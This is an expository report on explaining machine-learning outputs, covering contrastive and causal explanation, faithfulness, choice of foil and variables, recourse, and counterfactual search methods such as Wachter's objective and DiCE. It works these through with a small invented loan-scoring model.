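# Contrastive and causal explanations of machine-learning outputs, and whether they are true of the model

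## Contrastive explanation, causal explanation and faithfulness

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs to outputs, learned from examples. A bank's model takes in a loan application and returns a decision, an image classifier takes in pixels and returns a label, and a language model takes in text and returns more text. Nobody writes the rule that connects inputs to outputs, and for most models now in use, nobody can work it out by inspecting the trained model either. Explaining one output means giving the reason the model returned it for that input. Researchers call this a local explanation, while a global explanation covers how the model behaves over all its inputs.

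An explanation is contrastive if it explains why the model produced one output rather than another. It is causal if it identifies something that produced the output, so that changing that thing would, under stated conditions, change the output. An explanation is faithful if it is true of the model, which is a separate question from whether it is contrastive or causal.

### Post-hoc explanation

Some models, such as decision trees, hardly need explaining. Every node in a decision tree denotes a rule, as Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, so a reader can follow an input from the top of the tree to the answer. A neural network offers no such path. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) describe models whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values, and they doubt that people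 can fully understand how such a model decides. The usual response is to leave the model unchanged and use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output that a separate procedure produces afterwards. Some of these procedures treat the model as a black box and only run it on chosen inputs, while others also read its internal values.

A separate explanation procedure can be applied to a model that somebody else has already trained, but nothing guarantees that it will describe the model correctly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for avoiding this problem by building models that people can understand from the outset. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, the set of weights that many language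 networks use to determine how much each word counts. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that interpretation.

### A small loan model

An example small enough to check by hand will help. It comes from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, who use it in a discussion of the notices that American lenders must send to people they turn down. The model looks at four yes-or-no facts about an applicant: a short credit history (h), high use of the credit available on cards (u), a past late payment (d) and many recent credit inquiries (q). Each letter equals 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. The score is

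score = 4·h·u + 3·d + 2.5·q

so a short history and high card use add 4 points together and nothing apart. The weights are those of Shanklin and colleagues, who give them as additions to the log-odds of default. Their example has no cut-off. The one used here, under which the model refuses any score above 6, is an addition, made so that there is a decision to explain.

The applicant has all four marks against them and scores 9.5. The model refuses.

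| Change to the applicant's record | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | Refuse |
| Long credit history (h = 0) | 5.5 | Approve |
| Low card use (u = 0) | 5.5 | Approve |
| No late payment (d = 0) | 6.5 | Refuse |
| Few inquiries (q = 0) | 7 | Refuse |
| No late payment and few inquiries | 4 | Approve |

Four yes-or-no facts allow sixteen different records, and the model refuses only the three that combine a short history and high card use with at least one of the other two marks. A model this simple does not need a post-hoc method, but it is useful here because anyone can check a claim about it by arithmetic, which is not possible with a large network.

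### Fact, foil and the difference between them

Every event has many causes. The philosopher David Lewis lists some of the causes of a car crash: the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner, the approaching car. These act jointly, and each has further causes. Yet people accept very short explanations. The philosopher Peter Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. So something must determine which few causes an explanation includes.

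The question does much to determine which causes an explanation picks out. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognative science. The first finding listed is that people ask less why an event happened than why it happened instead of some other event. Following Lipton, Miller calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative that did not occur the foil.

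Miller illustrates this with an imaginary classifier of arthropods. In its table of features, a bee has six legs, five eyes, four wings and a stinger. A fly has six legs, five eyes, two wings and no stinger. A spider has eight legs and no wings. If someone asks why the classifier labelled a picture "bee" rather than "fly", the answer is the stinger or the extra wings, and mentioning the legs would be useless. If they ask why "bee" rather than "spider", the number of legs is a good answer, even though the picture, the label and the classifier are the same.

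Lipton turned this observation into a rule, the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q, that is, in the events that led to Q not happening.

The condition is easiest to apply when both of the contrasted events happened. For example, a second loan applicant has a short history, a late payment and many inquiries, but low card use. This person scores 5.5 and gets the loan, so we can ask why the model refused the first applicant and approved the second. The late payment added 3 points to the first applicant's score, so it contributed to the refusal. But the condition rules out the late payment, the inquiries and the short history because both applicants have them, which leaves high card use as the explanation.

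Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanations* that explaining each side separately and putting the two answers next to each other does not give the same result as a contrastive explanation. They adapt Lipton's condition to description logics, which are formal languages for storing facts and drawing conclusions from them. In their example, a company whose rule is to hire qualified experts in AI hires Alice and not Bob. Both are qualified, but Alice publishes on machine learning and Bob on pure mathematics. A full answer to "why Alice?" includes the fact that she is qualified. A full answer to "why not Bob?" might include the fact that he does not work in AI. This is true but need not match anything in the first answer, since it was publishing that made Alice an expert. Because the two explanations may share no features that Bob could compare, a contrastive explanation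 has to match up the two sides first.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question is contrastive. Most of those Miller surveys hold that every such question has a foil, stated or implied. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also reports, think that people ask some questions simply to learn how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and that these questions call for an unbroken chain of causes. For explaining models, this disagreement seems to matter less than a practical point both sides could accept, which is that when a question has a foil, the answer depends on it and somebody has to choose it.

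### The foil and the counterfactual

Writers use "counterfactual" for two different things, which causes a good deal of confusion. Miller calls an outcome that did not occur a foil, and uses "counterfactual" for a case in which a cause did not occur. For the refused applicant, the foil is approval, which is a possible output of the model, while low card use is a counterfactual and concerns the model's input.

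Removing the short history, removing the high card use, or removing the late payment and the inquiries together would each lead to the same foil, approval. Removing the late payment alone would not change the outcome. The difference condition is therefore not enough by itself when the question concerns a single applicant. This applicant was never approved, so there is no history of approval to compare with, and the explainer has to suppose one. The natural way is to write a counterfactual input, a changed version of the applicant's record, and run the model on it. The difference is then card use if the changed record has low card use, or credit history if it has a long credit history. The condition gives no reason to prefer one of these over the other.

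### Causes, interventions and structural models

So far this report has used "cause" in its everyday sense. Miller divides philosophical theories of causation into those that treat it as a transfer of something physical, such as energy, and those that treat it as dependence. The classic dependence theory holds that C caused E if E would not have happened without C. A later version replaces "without C" with the more definite idea of an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside while holding stated other things fixed. X is then a cause of Y if some intervention on X, with the other variables held at some values, changes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably external causal process with no essential connection to human action.

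The clause about holding other variables at some values matters because a variable's effect on the decision can depend on those values. If we set d to 0 for the refused applicant and leave the other variables unchanged, the score drops from 9.5 to 6.5, but the applicant is still refused. If we hold q at 0 and then set d to 0, the score drops from 7 to 4 and the refusal becomes an approval. The late payment is a cause of the score under either condition, but it makes a difference to the decision only when q is held at 0. A causal explanation that omits its conditions is therefore incomplete and can mislead.

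To keep track of this, Miller recommends the structural causal models of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. In such a model, exogenous variables get their values from outside, and each endogenous variable gets its value from other variables through its own function. An assignment of values to the variables is a context, and a model together with a context is a situation. For the loan model, the exogenous part is whatever put those entries in the applicant's file. The endogenous part consists of h, u, d and q, the joint penalty (4 if h and u are both 1, otherwise 0), the score (the joint penalty plus 3d plus 2.5q) and the decision (refuse if the score is above 6). An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. The variables downstream are then recalculated, while those upstream keep their values. Halpern and Pearl also use these models to define formally when one thing is an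 actual cause of another in a particular situation.

Trained models suit this way of thinking unusually well, because anyone with access to a model can change an input and run it again. An epidemiologist cannot rerun a patient's life without the smoking. But rerunning a model shows only how the model behaves. Setting u to 0 changes a number in a file, whereas an applicant who pays off a credit card by taking out another loan may also add to the inquiries. An explanation of an output is about the causal structure of the model, which is separate from the causal structure of the world.

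Intervention also distinguishes the information a model uses from the information it merely contains. Lyu and colleagues stress that a model may not use everything it encodes. For example, a translation system's internal values may represent the grammatical structure of a sentence even if the system does not use that information to translate. To explain why the system produced a translation, researchers must show that changing the information changes the output.

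An explanation can be both contrastive and causal, because "contrastive" describes the question and "causal" describes the answer. "The model refused rather than approved because card use was high on top of a short history" is both. The complete sum, 4 plus 3 plus 2.5, is causal but not contrastive, because it accounts for the score of 9.5 without comparing it with a particular alternative. An answer can also be contrastive without being causal. If the bank replies that it refused rather than approved because people with such records often fail to repay, that may be an excellent reason for the decision, but it does not explain what in the model produced it. Miller calls this a justification, an account of why a decision is good.

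Miller goes further and treats laying out a chain of causes as causal attribution, not explanation, though a person with enough skill might work out an explanation from it. This is surely right for a lay reader facing a neural network, but it is less convincing for an engineer who is looking for a bug and may want the chain itself.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can answer the right question and cite a cause but still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model arrived at its output. Earlier authors had often conflated the two.

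If the bank's letter gave low income as the reason for the refusal, most readers would find the explanation plausible, but it would be false because the model has no input for income. Many applicants would find it hard to believe a letter which said that the refusal would have stood even without the late payment, but the table shows that this is true.

An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. They also show how easily such explanations arise. A second network trained to imitate explanations written by people learns what people find natural to write, and nothing ensures that its text reflects the model that made the prediction.

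Jacovi and Goldberg object to asking people whether an explanation is faithful, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with explanations than without doesn't test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their results would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

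The opposite failure is a faithful explanation that people misread. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a second paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), examines text classifiers built in two stages, where the first stage selects some words and the second receives only those words. The selected words count as a faithful explanation in the accepted sense because they are the second stage's only input. But the first stage could choose an answer itself and signal it through the pattern of words it selects, for example by picking words near the beginning for one answer and near the end for the other. To test whether the patterns carried such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier on only the positions of the selected words. For one of these two-stage systems, it recovered the decision 69% of the time on film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, and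 41% of the time on news articles, where guessing gives 25%. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the second stage relied on the pattern, but it does show that a reader who assumes the words alone determined the decision may be mistaken. They conclude that faithfulness means attributing causes to the model accurately, and that a useful explanation must also fit what its readers will take it to mean.

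Shanklin and colleagues observe that an explanation must make a definite claim to be accurate, and that a bare list of features does not make one. For example, the list "short history, high card use" is true if it means that the refusal depended on these two features, since the score without them is 5.5, but false if it means that they were enough for a refusal, since alone they come to 4. Much of the disagreement over how to test faithfulness comes from this kind of ambiguity.

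Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation that is simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will misdescribe the model on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose asking instead whether an interpretation is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar point with Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A simplified account of a model can be just as useful if its readers know where it stops holding, but people who receive an explanation along with a decision seldom know this.

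### Behaviour and mechanism

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the model's reasoning process, whereas Shanklin and colleagues define it in terms of the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference matters because two models can make the same decisions through different processes. Suppose a second bank's program checks whether the applicant has both a short history and high card use, then whether there is a late payment or a run of inquiries, and refuses the loan if both checks succeed. It gives the same decision as the points model on all sixteen possible records. "With low card use the applicant would have got the loan" is therefore true of both programs, but "The late payment added 3 points" is true only of the points model, because the second program doesn't use points.

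The first statement is about behaviour, meaning which output is produced for each input, and the second is about mechanism, meaning the steps that compute the output. An explanation can be faithful to one and not to the other. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two banks are a counterexample, at least if reasoning means the steps of the computation. Shanklin and colleagues treat the choice between mechanism and behaviour as a choice between standards of accuracy. One could require that the internal computation use whatever the explanation names, or only that removing it lower the model's score. All eight published criteria that they analyse are based only on scores, and therefore test only behaviour.

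The purpose of a post-hoc explanation is a better guide than the term itself to whether it should describe a model's behaviour or its internal workings, because researchers use the term differently. Mittelstadt and colleagues use it for accounts of how a model behaved and reserve "transparency" for how it works inside, while Lyu and colleagues also count several methods that read a network's internal values as post-hoc. The refused applicant wants to know what a corrected record would have done, and a true statement about behaviour is enough for that. The bank may want to know what happens if it lowers the cut-off from 6 points to 5. In the points model, an applicant with only a late payment and many inquiries, who scores 5.5, would then lose the loan. The second program has no cut-off to lower, and comparing its sixteen decisions with those of the first would not have revealed this.

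## Choosing what the explanation should answer

Before a bank picks a method for explaining why it refused a loan, it must decide which outcome to compare the refusal with, what kinds of factors the explanation may cite, and whether the explanation is about the model or about borrowers. Each decision changes the correct answer, even for the same model and applicant.

### The foil

So far the loan model has had two outcomes, so approval was the only possible foil for a refusal. Suppose the bank adds a third. The model approves applicants who score up to 6, refers those who score above 6 and up to 8 to a member of staff, and refuses those who score above 8. The applicant with all four marks still scores 9.5, so the model still refuses them.

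If the question is why the model refused the applicant rather than referring them, the late payment alone is an answer, and so are the inquiries alone. Without the late payment the score is 6.5, and without the inquiries it is 7, and both scores lead to a referral. The short history doesn't answer this question, because removing it takes the score past the referral band. If the question is why the model refused rather than approved, the answers are the same as before: the short history, the high card use, or the late payment and the inquiries together. If the applicant asks only why they didn't get something better than a refusal, any one of the four marks is an answer.

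In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues measured the same effect in a language model that reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Such models tend to answer "entails" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. The researchers removed the information about this overlap from the model's internal values, as far as linear methods could find it, and measured how much the probability share of "entails" fell against each of the other answers. It fell by 0.433 against "neutral" and by 0.006 against "contradicts". Word overlap therefore explains much of why the model chose "entails" rather than "neutral", but almost none of why it chose "entails" rather than "contradicts".

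If an explanation doesn't state its foil, readers supply their own, and Jacovi and colleagues warn that it may be the wrong one. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, retells a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". That explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. A refusal letter can mislead in the same way. If a bank gives "late payment" as the reason it refused an application rather than referring it, the applicant may read it as the reason the application was refused rather than approved. The applicant will then expect a loan once the late payment is off the file, but will get a referral.

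Approval is usually the better foil for the applicant, because people mostly ask why when they expected a different outcome, and that expected outcome is the foil. Referral better suits a bank employee checking whether the line between referral and refusal is in the right place. When the bank can't find out what the person expected, it can at least name the foil it used.

### A similar case as the contrast

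Miller separates "rather than" questions, about why one thing happened instead of an alternative that never did, from questions about why two cases had different outcomes. The earlier comparison between a refused applicant and an approved one answered the second type of question.

When an explanation compares two real cases, whoever chooses the comparison case also determines the explanation. If a bank compares a rejected applicant with an approved one who differs only in having a long credit history, the explanation is credit history. If it chooses an approved applicant who has paid on time and made few inquiries, the explanation is late payment and inquiries.

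The two cases may also involve different models. Suppose an applicant with a short history, high card use and a late payment scores 7. They apply once before the bank introduces referrals and again afterwards with the same record. The old model refuses the first application, and the new model refers the second. A method that compares only inputs would find no difference between the two applications. Miller's formal definition covers such cases because it allows the difference to lie in the model's functions as well as in the values of its variables.

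Under that definition, an answer pairs something that helped to cause the fact with a different value of the same variable that would have helped to cause the alternative. Neither value has to be enough on its own. In Miller's imaginary classifier, both the stinger and the extra wings distinguish a bee from a fly. But if we take away only the stinger, the classifier returns "unknown" rather than "fly", because nothing in its table has four wings and no stinger. So changing a feature that truly distinguishes the fact from the alternative may not produce the alternative, and people who want to act on an explanation need to know whether it gives them only a difference or a change that would produce the alternative.

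### The variables

An explanation also needs a set of candidate causes, which Jacovi and colleagues describe fixing in advance. The candidates might be stretches of text, abstract concepts or examples from the training data. Their framework accepts any of these as long as someone can intervene on them.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, arranges the options by how closely they match ideas people already have. Features such as age and income mean something by themselves, unlike single pixels. Methods that test for human concepts, such as "striped", fall in between, but they miss anything the network relies on that nobody thought to put on the list of concepts to test.

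We can describe the loan model in terms other than its four inputs, even though those already have plain meanings. We could group card use, late payment and inquiries into one concept, "recent conduct". With good recent conduct the applicant would have scored 0, so recent conduct does explain the refusal. This explanation is short and easy to understand, but it leaves out that removing only the late payment would have led to a referral at best. We could instead name an internal variable, the joint penalty for a short history and high card use. Changing it from 4 to 0 gives a score of 5.5 and an approval. This explanation combines two separate answers and shows an engineer where they meet in the computation, but an applicant can't change the penalty directly.

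Large networks seldom contain internal variables this tidy. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit of an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. It adds that when researchers intervene on a unit that seems to represent a concept, the output generally does not change as the concept would suggest. Karimi is more optimistic and regards work on internal mechanisms as exact causal discovery, but agrees that researchers have to group a network's parts into larger variables because nobody can follow billions of them separately.

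Karimi concludes that no choice of variables is correct for every purpose, and the loan example supports this. An applicant can check and dispute an input such as a late payment. For an image, a concept is likely to be more useful than a pixel, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. An engineer who has to repair a network will eventually need its internal values.

### Features that are unrelated to the target

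The choice between explaining the model and explaining the world matters most when a model relies on a feature unrelated to its target, the quantity it learned to predict. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a simple example in which one input is a signal plus noise and the other is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second input from the first. If the signal is 2 and the noise is 3, the inputs are 5 and 3, and the model returns 5 − 3 = 2, the signal. Its weights are 1 and −1, so a faithful explanation treats the two inputs as equally important, even though the second input alone carries no information about the signal.

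Statisticians call an input like this a suppressor variable because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input. Unlike a suppressor, a confounded feature is associated with the target in the data, though perhaps for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. According to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), explanation methods do not distinguish between the two.

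*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In its simplified formula, blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random variation. If the reading is 125, a breakfast of 100 units accounts for the extra 40, but diabetes is the likelier reason if the patient ate nothing. For a given reading, a good model therefore lowers its estimate of diabetes as carbohydrate intake rises, and Shapley values, a popular way of dividing an output among the features, give high intake a negative score. A careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

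Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that examples like these expose a fault in the whole field. People want explanations to help them find faults in models and data, make scientific discoveries, or learn what to change in the world. Haufe and colleagues argue that all these uses assume that a feature with a non-zero score is statistically associated with the target. They report that this doesn't hold for many popular attribution methods or for counterfactual explanations. They blame the habit of designing an algorithm first and looking for uses afterwards, which leaves the algorithm as the only definition of what it measures. They propose that researchers start with what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on artificial data with known answers. In their example, a regulator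 who finds that a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex still doesn't know whether the model is exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from some other feature.

One could reply that an explanation that names a suppressor is correct about the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the application determines which of the two an explanation should be true to. They compared Shapley values that credit only the inputs a model uses, which are true to the model, with Shapley values that share the credit with correlated inputs, which are true to the data. For a model of loan defaults, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version true to the model. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of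 1,000 genes, and the version true to the data found more of the 40.

Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods only try to identify the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs exactly that. Their argument is strong against a doctor who takes every highlighted feature for a sign of disease, but weaker against the explanation itself, because deleting the suppressor as irrelevant would make the model worse.

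Much of the disagreement disappears once the intervention is stated in full. If the noise in the world rises from 3 to 4, both inputs rise with it, to 6 and 4, and the model still returns 2. If someone instead edits only the second input, from 3 to 4, the model returns 5 − 4 = 1. Changing the second input therefore changes the output when the first stays fixed, but not when the first moves with it as it does in reality.

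One could exclude suppressors altogether by scoring each feature on how well it predicts the target on its own, but Martin and Haufe object that this misses features that are informative only in combination. If the target is whether two coins landed the same way up, knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict it. Martin and Haufe's own method keeps such features, but it requires a diagram of what causes what in the world, which nobody can work out from the model.

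The reply that an explanation is correct about the model also assumes that the method has found what the model uses. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. Some were trained on images with a watermark mostly on the dogs, some on images with it equally often on both, and some on images without it. The first group had clearly learned to use the watermark, because their performance dropped sharply on images where it was no longer a clue. Yet five attribution methods gave the watermark high importance in all three groups, and whether it had been a clue in training barely affected the scores. The scores were not necessarily false, since a network can respond to a mark that was absent from its training images, but they were poor evidence of what the networks had learned.

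### Acting on an explanation

A refused applicant may want to know both why they were refused and what to do next. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) treats these as separate questions. Recourse means being able to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Finding a counterfactual input that the model approves and telling the applicant to match it may not be enough to provide recourse.

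*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows why a counterfactual input can be bad advice. Its imaginary lender adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and requires a total of $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one number changes, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant then needs a raise of only $10,000, not the $25,000 in the counterfactual input.

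Side effects can also work against the person. In another of their examples, a model suggests that farmers could grow more rice on higher ground. Higher ground is also colder, so moving there may not improve the predicted harvest. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features listed in a counterfactual input is guaranteed to work only if those features do not affect the model's other inputs.

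In the small loan model, changing the inquiries to "few" gives a score of 7 and a referral. But an applicant who waits for the inquiries to drop off the file may well have a long credit history by then, which would lower the score to 3 and result in an approval. To work this out, the adviser needs to know how credit files change over time, which the formula doesn't include.

Even an action that changes the decision may not change the outcome the model was meant to predict. If the refused applicant moves the card debt into a new loan, card use falls, the score drops to 5.5 and the bank approves, although the applicant owes as much as before. Similarly, Haufe and colleagues point out that treating a symptom can lower the risk a model predicts without affecting the disease.

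### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

Scientists often explain a model because they want to understand the phenomenon it predicts. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that an explanation need not show how the phenomenon works, however reliable the model is and however faithful the explanation is to it. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's outputs with what happened, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test involves examining how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

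They argue from three cases. In one real case, researchers trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and the explanations highlighted, among other things, the markers that show left and right. This highlighting was faithful to the networks, since swapping the markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches did. But the markers predicted infection only because the infected and uninfected images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

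Data from new hospitals would not help if the misleading feature accompanied the disease everywhere. Oh and Jin suggest that the way patients are positioned for the X-ray might be such a feature. A model that relies on positioning would then make the same predictions on every available population as a model that relies on signs of the disease. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but someone would have to already suspect positioning to arrange that case deliberately.

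In the last case, the model is right about every input and uses no misleading feature. Two such models can still compute their outputs differently, and at most one of them does so in a way that matches the phenomenon. Suppose a researcher wants to know how the first of the two banks described earlier reaches its original approve-or-refuse decisions, and trains a model that turns out identical to the second bank's program. The model predicts all sixteen decisions correctly, but a faithful explanation of it describes two checks and no points, which is false of the first bank.

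Yet the researcher does learn something true about the first bank, such as that low card use would have got this applicant the loan. Oh and Jin count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure, along with causes and mechanisms, but their conclusion seems too strong here. If a model matches a system on every input, including inputs that experimenters have set, its claims about what other inputs would produce are also true of the system, and only the mechanism remains unknown. Validation on data collected without intervention establishes much less. For example, an ideal diabetes model is as accurate as its inputs allow for patients as they arrive at the clinic, but feeding them more carbohydrate would not protect them.

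Freiesleben and colleagues show that a model can support claims about associations in the world. In their example, a network predicts the maths grades of Portuguese school students from everything recorded about them. Averaging its predictions over students who have the same grade in Portuguese estimates the maths grade that typically goes with that language grade. The estimate is good for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 out of 20 and unreliable outside that range, where there are few students. It does not show that better Portuguese would improve anyone's maths. The same procedure gives a sensible result in the breakfast example. Averaged over patients who ate the same amount, an ideal model's estimated risk of diabetes is 15% whatever the amount, because 15% of patients have diabetes and breakfast alone is not associated with having it.

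Oh and Jin do not dispute this, since they exclude purely predictive regularities from what they call structure. They also accept that an explanation can suggest a hypothesis about causes, provided theory or experiment gives independent reason to take the hypothesis seriously.

One way round Oh and Jin's argument would be to allow only models whose parts are connected in the same way as the causes in the world. They answer that the modeller has then assumed the structure, so a faithful explanation only reproduces that assumption. This is correct about the connections, but the data can still determine how strong each one is. A lender who assumes that missed payments lead to default could learn from such a model how much each missed payment raises the risk, but not whether the assumption was right.

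## Finding the smallest change of input that gives another output

An explainer can produce an answer such as "With low card use, the model would have approved you" for almost any model, without knowing how the model works inside. The explainer fixes the foil, chooses a measure of distance between inputs, searches for a nearby input that gets the foil, runs the model on it, and reports how it differs from the original.

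A counterfactual input is valid if the model returns the claimed output for it. The change is minimal if no smaller change, by the chosen measure, produces that output.

### Wachter's objective

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation problem. Find the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

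Here x is the original input, x′ is the candidate, f is the trained model and y′ is the desired output. The first term grows as the model's output moves away from the target, and the second grows as the candidate moves away from the original. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. If λ is small, the best candidate is close to x, because moving further away would increase the second term more than it would reduce the weighted first term. Wachter and colleagues therefore solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough to the target.

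This search adjusts the input while keeping the model's weights fixed. The software used to train the model can also run the search, because training makes the same kind of adjustment to the weights while keeping the data fixed. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step makes things worse, so researchers start it from several random points and keep the best result.

The distance d is the sum of the sizes of the changes in each feature, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation. This deviation is the median of the absolute differences between each person's value and the feature's median. Suppose it is £10,000 for income and 1 for the number of open loans. A raise of £5,000 then adds 0.5 to d, and closing one loan adds 1. Without the scaling, the raise would count as 5,000 times as large as closing a loan. Adding up the sizes of the changes, instead of their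 squares, also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which are easier to explain.

The choice of distance can greatly change the result. Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race, with 0 as the average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, the network predicts −0.57, and they looked for the smallest change that would raise this to 0. With plain squared distances, the answer was a grade average of 8.4 and a test score of 20.6, although American grade averages normally stop at about 4. Grade averages have a much narrower range than test scores, so this impossible jump counted as a small change. With the scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the test score rose to 34.9.

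The last check, running the model on the result, matters because the objective only rewards getting near the target. Suppose the loan model approves scores up to 6, and we set the search's target to 6. Removing the late payment gives 6.5 and lowering card use gives 5.5. Both scores are 0.5 from the target, so the first term of the objective is the same for both, but the model approves only the 5.5.

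### The three minimal changes in the loan example

Checking all sixteen records of the loan model shows that the three routes to approval given earlier are the only ones without unnecessary changes. These are removing the short history, {h}, removing the high card use, {u}, and removing both the late payment and the inquiries, {d, q}. Every other route includes all the changes in at least one of these three.

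Whether all three count as smallest depends on what "smallest" means. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) distinguish between subset-minimal and cardinality-minimal changes. A change is subset-minimal if no smaller part of it gives the other output, and cardinality-minimal if no change that gives the other output alters fewer features. {d, q} is subset-minimal but not cardinality-minimal.

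Scaling by the median absolute deviation doesn't help to rank the three changes. If more than half of all applicants give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, the deviation is zero, and we can't divide by it. Someone has to choose a weight for each change instead. The weights below are invented.

| Costs of changing h, u, d, q | {h} | {u} | {d, q} | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | {h} or {u} |
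| 10, 2, 4, 1 | 10 | 2 | 5 | {u} |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | {d, q} |

The model is the same in every row. The second row might suit an applicant who wants a loan soon, since building a credit history takes time. The third might suit someone who suspects that their file contains another person's late payment and inquiries, and wants to know whether correcting it would help.

The search procedure can also unintentionally determine which change is found. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) describes CFNOW, a program that first finds any valid change and then improves it. A simple version for the loan model would start from a record with no marks and put the marks back one at a time, keeping each one that still leaves the loan approved. If it tries the short history and high card use first, it ends with {d, q}. If it tries the late payment, inquiries and short history first, it ends with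 {u}.

### Several changes at once

One response is to report more than one change. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built DiCE, which searches for a whole set of counterfactual inputs together. It minimises

average output penalty + λ₁ · average distance from the original − λ₂ · diversity

The output penalty falls to zero once a candidate is safely past the model's threshold, so moving it further past does not reduce the penalty. Diversity is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + D), where D is the distance between two counterfactual inputs. For two inputs, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

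We can try this on the loan model with the weights Mothilal and colleagues chose, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. We measure distance as the share of the four facts that differ, and take the output penalty to be zero.

| Pair of changes | Average distance from the original | Diversity | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {h} and {u} | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.43 |
| {u} and {d, q} | 0.375 | 0.67 | −0.49 |
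| {h} and {u, d, q} | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.50 |

The last pair is selected, although lowering card use would have been enough without the other two changes. An applicant who received it might conclude that all three changes were necessary. DiCE's trimming step restores features to their original values as long as the new decision holds, but it applies only to numerical features, so it wouldn't help here.

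Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, credit and bail. Nearly all the counterfactual inputs it returned were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. Methods without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or invalid inputs as the number requested rose. The trade-off was that DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input.

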